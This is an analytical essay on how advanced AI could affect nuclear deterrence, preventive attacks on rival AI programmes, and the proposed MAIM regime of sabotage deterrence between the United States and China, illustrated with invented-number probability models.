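An attacker might not have to find every weapon if it could stop the order to fire. The American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network includes more than 150 systems, among them satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, ground radars and airborne command posts. AI might help an attacker locate its mobile parts. It would do little against the deepest command bunkers, some of them about 700 metres underground, because the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them.

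Winter-Levy is least sure about cyber attacks. AI already helps find flaws in software, and outsiders cannot know which flaws exist in secret military networks. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack early-warning systems outright, but might confuse them or delay a response. A delay of a few hours could matter if the attacker used it to hunt down the remaining launchers.

But the intruder would probably need to stay inside the network for some time before attacking, and a victim who discovered this could conclude that an attack was starting. The intruder could rehearse only on a copy of the network built from incomplete knowledge. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, and that their basic technology is decades old. Air-gapping critical systems, which means keeping them physically disconnected from outside networks,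 offers more protection. Fearon adds that damage to communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

Some states have also prepared to retaliate without their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to fire if the crew concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), people disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to attack.

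### The arithmetic of a disarming first strike

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding such an attack would be. Suppose a state has 300 launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. On average, three launchers would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance per launcher, the chance of destroying them all would rise to about 74 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.98 per cent per launcher.

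Missile defence can make up for some of the misses. If the attacker destroys 99 per cent of the launchers and its interceptors stop nine in ten of the remaining warheads, each warhead has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that none gets through is then about 74 per cent, the same as if the attacker had destroyed 99.9 per cent of the launchers and had no interceptors.

These results depend heavily on assuming that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. If, at the opposite extreme, all 300 launchers shared the same fate, the attacker would have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all of them and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors would still be three, but the chance that none survived would be 99 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

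Launchers that wait for orders from the same command network are not fully independent, because losing the network can stop all of them from firing. Suppose the attacker has an even chance of disabling the network for long enough to destroy whatever survived the first wave. If the attempt fails, the attacker is left with the original 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. Its overall chance of escaping retaliation rises from 5 per cent to about 52 per cent, although it has become no better at finding launchers in the first wave. With a nine-in-ten chance of disabling the network, the figure is about 90 per cent. Arrangements such as letters of last resort matter so much because they allow a surviving crew to act when the network is down.

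An attack can also fail because one flaw affects many strikes at once. A decoy that fools tracking software in one valley will probably fool it in the next. Suppose the defender has 300 launchers with one warhead each, and the software normally lets the attacker destroy each launcher 99.9 per cent of the time. Suppose also that there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender has found a trick that saves half of them. The average number of survivors rises from 0.3 to about 15, and if the trick works, the attacker faces about 150 warheads. The attacker cannot measure this chance in advance, because the defender will not reveal the trick until it is needed.

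The number of surviving warheads needed to deter an attack is partly a political question. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics hold that retaliation by even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be so terrible that the United States gains nothing from a better first strike. The other school, which has long shaped American policy, favours targeting the enemy's nuclear forces to reduce the harm they can do, a strategy called damage limitation. Its supporters see losing two cities as very different from losing 20. If they are right, AI could make American threats more believable, and so change how crises turn out, long before it made a disarming first strike reliable.

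### Fearon's case, and the replies to it

Fearon thinks that AGI, a term he uses broadly to include superintelligence, could end mutual vulnerability only by providing a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he expects neither. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, without a realistic test beforehand. AGI could run better simulations, but they would still depend on assumptions about the enemy that nobody could check. He does not see how even a very capable system could give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the chance of success.

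Intelligence also cannot supply information that isn't available. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private. No AI can predict that choice in advance, or the route that a launcher crew picks at random. A state that feared for its deterrent could combine random movement with more decoys, stricter air-gapping and other means of delivery, most of which would not require AGI. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon concludes that even huge economic growth from AGI would not allow a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

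Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, including inventions that nobody can foresee. These countermeasures to known technologies may not work against such inventions. Fearon compares this style of argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He says that if AGI can do anything physics allows, there is no way to protect against it and little left to discuss. His complaint about the style of argument is fair, but it does not show that the inventions are impossible.

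Edward Geist, one of the RAND researchers behind the 2018 study, argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, which would mean that no computer could do it, however advanced. Winter-Levy thinks the problem is very hard but is not sure he would go that far.

Goldstein and Salib are undecided about whether advanced AI could remove a state's ability to retaliate. They discuss the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligent AI could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They say he could be right, but that physics limits how much useful information can travel through churning seawater. They think the most common mistake about AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to imagine that it can do anything.

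Fearon is most convincing when he argues against the idea that a leader could be sure a first strike would succeed, but a frightened leader may strike without being sure. Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will go first than about an attack out of the blue. In Schelling's model, better odds of limiting the damage would raise *h*, the value of a successful surprise attack, and so lower the threshold for striking first.

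Many of the countermeasures also take time. Winter-Levy says that the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. A rival can watch the United States build a missile shield or place sensors in the sea over several years, but it may not notice when US analysis of existing images improves. The fastest improvements may therefore be the hardest to counter, although better analysis of existing data alone seems unlikely to expose every submarine.

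Pimpale doubts that more time would save a country that is far behind in AI, because each new silo might cost more to build than the leader would pay to neutralise it. But the leader would also need time. Winter-Levy expects that even after a sudden breakthrough, armed forces would need much longer to test it and change their plans. Lalwani asks whether an American president, if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, would believe it enough to launch hundreds of warheads. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly, when the risk of retaliation was much lower.

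### Why a false belief can be dangerous

In the volume that includes Fearon's chapter, the editors draw on a warning from another contributor, Karl Mueller. The fear that a rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike could drive a state to act first, for example against the rival's AI programme, even if such a strike is technically unrealistic.

Such fears are hard to dispel, because no government can prove that it is unable to find submarines. Satellites wanted mainly for conventional operations could also make China and the United States worry about their nuclear forces. Fetter and Sankaran report that China launched more than 400 satellites in two years as part of an effort to improve military surveillance and targeting, and that the United States is building large constellations of its own. Such constellations can also be reassuring, because large numbers of small satellites in low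 orbit could replace the few that now provide missile warning and communications, and would be harder for an attacker to knock out.

A state that thinks its deterrent is in danger can disperse its weapons to make them harder to hit. But Winter-Levy warns that driving launchers faster makes accidents more likely. Dispersal can also look like preparation for war.

The state might rely more on launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. Its leaders would then have to decide within minutes based on sensor data, so a false alarm would be much more dangerous.

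A threatened state could also let more people order a launch. As far as the public knows, only the president can do so in the United States. Goldstein and Salib suggest that Washington might spread this authority more widely if it feared that AI-guided drones could assassinate the president. More officers could then start a war by mistake or without permission. Some states might install "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals, so a breakdown in communications could be catastrophic. Goldstein and Salib even imagine a weak state threatening to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could stop.

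The dangers of building more weapons are less obvious. If the state in the illustration doubles its launchers to 600, and the attacker still destroys each with 99 per cent probability, the chance that none survives falls from about 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. If the attacker destroys each with 99.9 per cent probability, doubling reduces that chance only from about 74 per cent to about 55 per cent, so a state that fears very capable AI would want many more launchers. Its rival may then build more too, following the logic of the security dilemma.

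Horowitz expects the least secure states to take the greatest risks with AI. A government that fears losing its second-strike capability may think speed is its only protection and hand decisions to fast, poorly tested software, which a government that trusts its capability has little reason to do. He admits there is little evidence so far, because states have barely begun to add modern AI to their nuclear systems. He also expects periods of hype, when people overestimate a new technology. During such a period, one government could overrate its ability to disarm its rival while the rival overrates the same danger, and neither would have a safe way to find out it was wrong.

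Lalwani advises governments to be careful how they talk about racing to advanced AI or being first to build a wonder weapon, because such talk could make nuclear competition riskier and more expensive.

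## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme

A government that believes its rival is close to building a decisive weapon might attack the project before it succeeds, and American analysts now discuss this openly. In *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, the analyst Stokes considers a surprise breakthrough that brings China to AGI first, or close to it. Stokes writes that Washington should then consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, perhaps even before China has AGI. American agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit, which weapons to use, and what the strikes might lead to.

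Data centres are already targets in conventional war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Those strikes are a limited precedent for an attack on China's AI programme, because China has nuclear weapons and the two Gulf states do not.

### The commitment problem

War harms both sides, so two governments that can foresee how a war would end should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes how a commitment problem can prevent this even if neither government is irrational or misinformed. Suppose one of them is growing stronger. It can sincerely offer its rival generous terms, but nobody can hold it to those terms once it is strong enough to demand better ones. The declining state foresees this and may prefer to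 fight now, while its chances are better.

In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 a year. The rising state would win a war this year with probability *p*₁, and from next year on with a higher probability *p*₂. The winner keeps everything for good. War costs the declining state *c*, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit now. The declining state attacks at once if

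*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

A state would attack if its rival's chance of victory were about to rise by enough to outweigh the losses from fighting, even with the future given somewhat less weight than the present.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why a bargain fails. Suppose *δ* is 0.9, so the whole prize is worth 10 today. The rising state's chance of victory is about to go from 40 to 80 per cent, and in a war each side would lose the equivalent of one year of the prize, worth 1. Fighting now is worth 5 to the declining state (60 per cent of 10, minus 1). If it waits, its rival will be able to demand 90 per cent of the prize every year, so peace is worth only 1.9 to it, even if the rival gives up its whole share in the first year. Both states would prefer a permanent deal that gave the rising state between 30 and 50 per cent a year to fighting now, but the rising state cannot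 commit to not demanding 90 per cent later.

A promise by either the United States or China never to exploit superintelligence against the other would have this weakness. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments. That help would have to come before the shift in power that made the commitments necessary.

A nuclear-armed opponent changes the calculation in two ways. First, it makes *c*, the cost of war, enormous. In the example, the declining state stops wanting to fight once war costs more than five years of the prize, even though its rival can take everything from the second year on. (At costs this high the formula needs adjusting, because the rival cannot demand more than the whole prize.) A nuclear exchange would cost far more than five years of almost anything two governments might bargain over, except their survival.

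The other change is that a declining state with its own second-strike capability has less to fear from decline, because its rival cannot simply take what it wants, however rich or technologically advanced it becomes. Advanced AI could weaken the declining state's deterrent while leaving its rival's intact. A state that expected to lose its deterrent would have much more to fear from waiting, but attacking would still mean striking a rival that could already destroy its cities.

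### Burdette and Demelash on AGI

The fullest application of this reasoning to AI comes from two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They ask what continued progress towards AGI would mean for international stability. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in their framework:

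1. the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
2. how well the available ways of preventing it would work
3. what those ways would cost
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger.

The first variable depends on beliefs about AI. Burdette and Demelash find that the pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to risk an attack. The second and third variables depend on how a country builds its AI. A programme that relies on a few huge data centres is easier to cripple than one spread over many protected sites.

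The fourth variable looks bad for the United States and China. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes each side as having extremely negative views of the other's intentions. It also argues that both will want to avoid an unwanted war, so hostility alone doesn't make an attack likely.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

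A state with a monopoly on AGI may also have reasons to attack a rival that is catching up, although most discussion of preventive attack imagines a frightened state that is behind. The leader would lose relative power as the rival caught up. It knows from experience that AGI works, whereas a state that is behind has to act on a forecast. It may also have new weapons that make an attack look less risky. These reasons seem strong to me only if the monopoly is valuable and the rival is close, because a state that expected to stay far ahead could wait.

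If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger of war continues after somebody wins the race. Sarah Kreps, in her volume with colleagues, puts most of the danger earlier, in a long period before AGI when nobody knows who is ahead. The two views are compatible because Kreps is mainly worried about miscalculation, while Burdette and Demelash are asking about deliberate attack.

Clark argues that if leaders are more likely to attack when they believe in powerful AI, government advisers could make war more likely by explaining how powerful it may become. He does not recommend silence, but he thinks the case for informing leaders is less conclusive than it first appears. If advisers stay silent, leaders might learn what AI can do in the middle of a crisis.

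### When an attack would pay

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A government is deciding whether to attack a rival's AI programme. Let *s* be the chance that the attack works, *r* the chance that the rival would otherwise come to dominate, and *L* the loss from being dominated. Let *q* be the chance that the attack leads to a nuclear exchange, *N* the cost of that exchange, and *C* all the other costs, such as conventional fighting and lost trade. The attack is worth making only if

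*s·r·L* > *q·N* + *C*.

Suppose the attack has an even chance of working, the rival has a 20 per cent chance of achieving dominance, and being dominated is half as bad as a nuclear exchange. If *N* is the harm from a nuclear exchange, the attack avoids an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.2 × *N*/2, or 0.05*N*. Even with no other drawbacks, the attack would do more harm than good on average if it had more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a nuclear exchange. Yudkowsky proposed the same trade to avoid human extinction rather than domination by a rival.

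The break-even risk moves a great deal with the government's beliefs:

| Situation | *s* | *r* | *L* | Highest acceptable *q* if *C* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.2 | *N*/2 | 5% |
| The rival has dispersed its data centres | 0.1 | 0.2 | *N*/2 | 1% |
| Leaders think domination is nearly certain | 0.5 | 0.9 | *N*/2 | 22.5% |
| They also think it as bad as a nuclear exchange | 0.5 | 0.9 | *N* | 45% |

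The last two rows involve the same weapons and targets as the first. Only the leaders' opinions about AI and about their rival have changed. That change raises the risk of nuclear war they would accept from 5 to 45 per cent.

In practice *s* and *q* tend to rise together, because an attack thorough enough to work is also more likely to start a war. With *r* and *L* as in the starting case, a missile campaign with a 60 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of causing a nuclear exchange avoids an expected loss of 0.06*N* but adds one of at least 0.2*N*. A cyberattack with a 10 per cent chance of success avoids an expected loss of just 0.01*N*, but it may still be worth trying if its chance of causing an exchange is 0.5 per cent. A government that would never bomb a rival's data centres might therefore be tempted to sabotage them.

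The chance *q* should also include only the risk the attack adds. Leaders who already expect a war will see less reason to hold back, which is why the perceived inevitability of conflict matters so much in Burdette and Demelash's framework.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar decision about nuclear weapons several times. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, some American officers and officials argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal. NSC-68, a policy paper that President Harry Truman's advisers wrote in 1950, rejected preventive war. They found the idea morally repugnant, doubted that atomic bombing alone would make Moscow surrender, and expected that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The Soviet Union had barely begun to build nuclear weapons, so *q·N* was fairly small, and *C* was large enough to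 decide the matter.

American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964. Kennedy's government sounded out Khrushchev about the Chinese programme and found him uninterested. A State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the military balance. In September 1964, a month before China's first test, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. Five years later, after fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, Soviet officials hinted that they might strike the Chinese programme. By then China had a few nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

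The governments that did attack chose weaker targets, none of which had nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined by striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

A government that wants to stop a rival from getting the bomb has to strike before the rival has it, so we should expect most targets to be unarmed even if deterrence did nothing. But deterrence also gives the attacker a deadline, because attacking becomes much more dangerous once the rival can retaliate. In the AI race that deadline passed long ago, since the United States and China were both nuclear powers decades before either had an AI programme worth attacking.

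However, nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack on their owner's territory. In June 2025, Ukraine used smuggled drones to hit Russian bombers, some of which could carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so the case is only loosely comparable to a peacetime attack by China or the United States. But it is a reason not to assume that *q* is close to 1 for every conventional strike on a nuclear power.

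The record also gives reason for caution about *s*. After Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq pursued the bomb through a larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. An attack that destroys a facility may therefore leave the danger in place or make it harder to detect. Delay could matter more in an AI race, where a few months might let the attacker catch up, but only if the attacker's own programme survived retaliation.

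### Reasons for doubt, and the Cuban precedent

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that either superpower would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying a rival's AI programme may not be feasible. Both superpowers have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

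The first reason is the least dependable, because a demonstration could quickly remove it. Some evidence suggests that it holds for now. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. These views offer some reassurance that a state that is behind will not attack out of desperation, but less that a leader will not attack as its advantage slips.

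Mazarr, who also works at RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through "a thousand incremental steps", so no country would gain complete dominance in a single moment and its rival would have no clear point at which to strike. But the commitment problem can also lead to war during a steady decline, if the decline is large enough and the declining state expects it to continue. Gradual progress does leave time to negotiate and to copy the leader. Mazarr accepts that his conclusion could change if a clear threshold appeared. Rendall and colleagues likewise think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion.

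Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. If he is right about the targets, *s* is low for a conventional attack, and a nuclear attack would start the nuclear exchange that the attacker should fear. But an attacker might not need to hit every site. If most of the work towards AGI took place in a few giant data centres, destroying those could cause a serious delay.

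Rendall and colleagues reply to the third reason that leaders have accepted nuclear risk before, as in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the odds of war between one in three and even. If Kennedy meant it, he accepted a risk several times higher than the 5 per cent in the illustration, over missiles that did not remove America's ability to retaliate.

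In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and they were in Cuba, not on Soviet soil. He chose a blockade over the air strike that some of his advisers wanted, which gave Khrushchev time to withdraw the missiles, and he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis is good evidence that a leader will run a high risk of nuclear war to reverse a threatening change, but weaker evidence that one would start by attacking a nuclear power's homeland over a danger that might exist only as files and test results.

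### What players do in war games

No state has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AGI programme, so researchers have used games to study the question. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game in which teams play the main actors in the AI race, including the American and Chinese governments. The game's developers found that governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. They say this concern has grown over time.

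This seems to conflict with Burdette and Demelash, who expect attacks to come more often from a state protecting a monopoly. The design of the game may explain part of the difference. People who play a game about transformative AI already accept that it could arrive, so they largely lack the disbelief that restrains real leaders, and they don't lose real cities if they misjudge the risk.

RAND has built a game called Breakwater to study preventive attack more directly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) sets out the questions behind it: under what conditions competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival down, how beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect the risks they will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early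 plays. They can suggest what to look for, but they cannot provide a value for *q* or a probability of attack.

### Taiwan

China could damage the American AI programme without attacking American territory. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, makes advanced AI chips designed by leading American companies. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would add to the tension over the island and make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

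Taiwan's chip factories could affect whether China attacks the island and whether the United States defends it. As long as China, like the United States, relies on these factories, it has an economic reason not to disrupt them. As American export controls cut China off from the best chips, that reason weakens, and a blockade or invasion would hurt the United States more relative to China. Washington has more reason to fight for Taiwan if it thinks the AI race depends on the island's factories. Beijing might then see American preparations to defend Taiwan as part of an effort to dominate AI.

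Closing the factories would be a poor way to stop an imminent breakthrough, because chips already installed in American data centres would keep working for years. The attack would only slow the growth of American computing power. In the board game, interruptions to the chip supply also slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. Capturing the factories might not help China much either, since they depend on foreign equipment, software and expertise. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, and chips are more likely to affect when Beijing acts, or how hard Washington resists, than to be the whole reason for a war.

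A war over Taiwan could turn nuclear even if neither side had planned it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, ran an exercise called Azure Dragon with 15 academics, military officers, congressional staff members and think-tank experts, followed by AI simulations. Its central finding was that intense conventional fighting between the United States and China over the island could lead to limited nuclear war. Nuclear use in the region would not automatically lead to an all-out exchange, but the exercise suggested that it would stay limited only under a narrow and fragile range of conditions. The exercise shows that such escalation is plausible, but it had too few players to indicate how often it would happen.

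A war over Taiwan would also change the case for attacking data centres. The two governments would already be facing many of the harms that make up *C*, as well as a risk of nuclear escalation. An attack on the rival's AI programme would add less to those harms and that risk than it would in peacetime, so a government that had rejected the idea for years might reconsider it in the first weeks of the war.

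## Deterring a bid for superintelligence by threat of sabotage

A government prepared to attack a rival's AI programme has reason to say so early, because the warning might persuade the rival to hold back. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the regime Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described in 2025, depends on such warnings. They presented it both as a prediction of how states will behave and as a policy for making that behaviour less dangerous.

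### The prediction and the policy

A state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of it, but would endanger them as well as itself if it lost control. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that rivals would disable the project before finding out which would happen. Since every government can foresee this, they expect none to try for dominance.

The mildest forms of interference are espionage and covert operations that spoil the training of a model. Open cyberattacks come next, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder. Starting at the bottom gives the other side a chance to stop before anyone fires a missile.

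The policy aims to make this sequence predictable. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate and what they would do about them. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and would allow enough inspection to show whether a site was being used to run a consumer service or to develop superintelligence. They would also deliberately leave their data centres vulnerable enough for rivals to sabotage.

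In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney treats the prediction of sabotage and the policy of deterrence as separate conclusions. States might sabotage each other's projects whatever anyone recommends, and a government that expects sabotage could just as well respond by hardening its data centres.

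### Prevention in place of retaliation

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM the sabotage comes before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. They call this pre-emption, although it is closer to prevention. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from the comparison about how a nuclear power would respond to similar efforts.

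Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD because it requires both sides to keep the ability to strike first, at least against AI projects.

MAD also succeeds only if nobody ever carries out the threat, whereas states might carry out MAIM's threat of sabotage many times on a small scale. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis describes two tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly.

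Small risks add up when states take them repeatedly. Suppose that each act of sabotage has a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to a nuclear exchange, independently of the others. A government might accept that risk once, but the chance of at least one exchange rises to about 10 per cent over 20 acts and about 22 per cent over 50. The risk per act might fall if governments came to see sabotage as routine, as they largely see espionage, or rise if each act added to a grievance.

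Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, which survived even though its assumptions often fit reality poorly. They want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can build a more stable regime with better verification. A shorter period would mean fewer acts of sabotage, if the better regime arrives.

### The argument in three claims

Delaney restates the prediction as three claims. He assumes that the United States leads in AI and China does the sabotage, though the roles could be reversed.

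1. China will expect to lose its government, or its place among the great powers, if the United States alone has superintelligence.
2. Given that expectation, China will interfere with American AI development and set it back by six months or more.
3. Faced with this, the United States will give way before the conflict can grow into a world war.

Delaney thinks it about 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose its power. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one, and Chinese spies would probably see much of what was happening in poorly secured American laboratories. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, and even a government that was very well informed about American AI might not foresee its military effects.

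The gap might also stay small. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, estimated that China was only about six months behind in 2025 and thought it could probably steal American models if it wanted to. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on their article that six months could matter a great deal once progress accelerated. James Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that nuclear deterrence would survive. That would give China less reason to take extreme measures, but only if its leaders shared his confidence.

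Delaney puts the chance that China would act at about 60 per cent. Governments accept great risks to protect their sovereignty, and the commitment problem makes it hard for China to trust any American promise of good behaviour. As a partial remedy, he suggests that the United States train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts that Washington would want to bind itself so tightly.

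Fear of war is the main reason to expect restraint. According to Delaney, China apparently has no long-range missile that could hit the American mainland and that Washington could recognise as non-nuclear, so a conventional strike on a data centre could look like the start of a nuclear attack. Of the possible Chinese actions he lists, he considers the use of nuclear weapons the least likely, whether directly against AI sites or high above the country to disable electronics over a wide area. Washington would hardly see either as a limited action against AI rather than a nuclear attack.

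Russia may be more tempted to interfere than China, in Delaney's view, because it has little chance of competing in AI by other means.

**Would the United States give way?** Delaney again puts the chance at about 60 per cent. Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But giving way might look weak, and Chinese warnings have come to nothing so often that Washington might assume a bluff. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about China reaching AGI first. How seriously participants considered steps that would help American AI but might damage crisis stability depended partly on how much they thought the first country would gain. Officials who expect the winner to take everything may be the least willing to stop.

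Multiplying the three estimates gives Delaney about a 25 per cent chance that the whole prediction comes true. They also imply probabilities for the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States gives way | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not give way | 17% |

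The last outcome raises the most concern about nuclear war, because China would have carried out serious attacks without ending the race. If one such confrontation in ten led to a nuclear exchange, this outcome alone would contribute a risk of about 1.7 per cent. Failed or minor attacks, which fall under the second outcome, could add to that risk. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and they are not independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight on.

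### Would rivals see a bid coming?

MAIM works only if governments notice a bid for superintelligence in time and do not mistake something else for one. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to watch, but AI also improves through better algorithms and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model came as a surprise partly because it needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A breakthrough might also happen faster than spies could report it, or at any of many sites. More intensive spying would also create tension, because an agent who can monitor a rival's research can usually steal it too.

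Arnold worries about mistakes in both directions. American agencies might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. They might also overlook a new model design and let China win unopposed. The second mistake could be so damaging that governments would act on doubtful evidence to avoid it. Each government would expect the other to do the same, which would give both a reason to strike first.

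The rarer bids for superintelligence are, the larger the share of alarms that will be false. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a bid in any year, and that intelligence agencies detect nine bids in ten but also raise a false alarm in one of every ten years without a bid. Only about a third of their alarms would be real. A government that attacked at every alarm would hit harmless programmes about twice as often as dangerous ones, and would risk war each time.

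Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. They argue that governments would be just as frightened and badly informed without MAIM, and that inspections would improve their information. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that rejecting MAIM would remove the danger. But a declared policy of sabotage makes an attack the expected response to an alarm, so false alarms become more dangerous until the inspections work. Arnold points out that some AI-assisted inspection tools MAIM may eventually need do not exist yet.

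### Where would the red line be?

In the MIRI essay, Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. A rival must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing it, the state making the threat must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. The threatening state must also be able and willing to carry out the sabotage. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must take harms and gains into account when it decides what to do.

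Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Abecassis thinks this is too late, because a rival might by then be a short step from a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. AI also takes over research gradually, so there may be no particular day when the rival crosses the line. He also finds the plan circular, because threats of sabotage are supposed to win access for inspectors, but a state needs inspectors to know when to carry out its threats.

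Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Similarly, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe uses of AI. An earlier line would reduce the risk of a misunderstanding close to the moment of greatest danger. But it would delay some benefits of AI, as Abecassis accepts, and expose far more projects to the threat of sabotage.

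Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require a precise red line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their limits through regular talks. If talks failed, a government could use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far.

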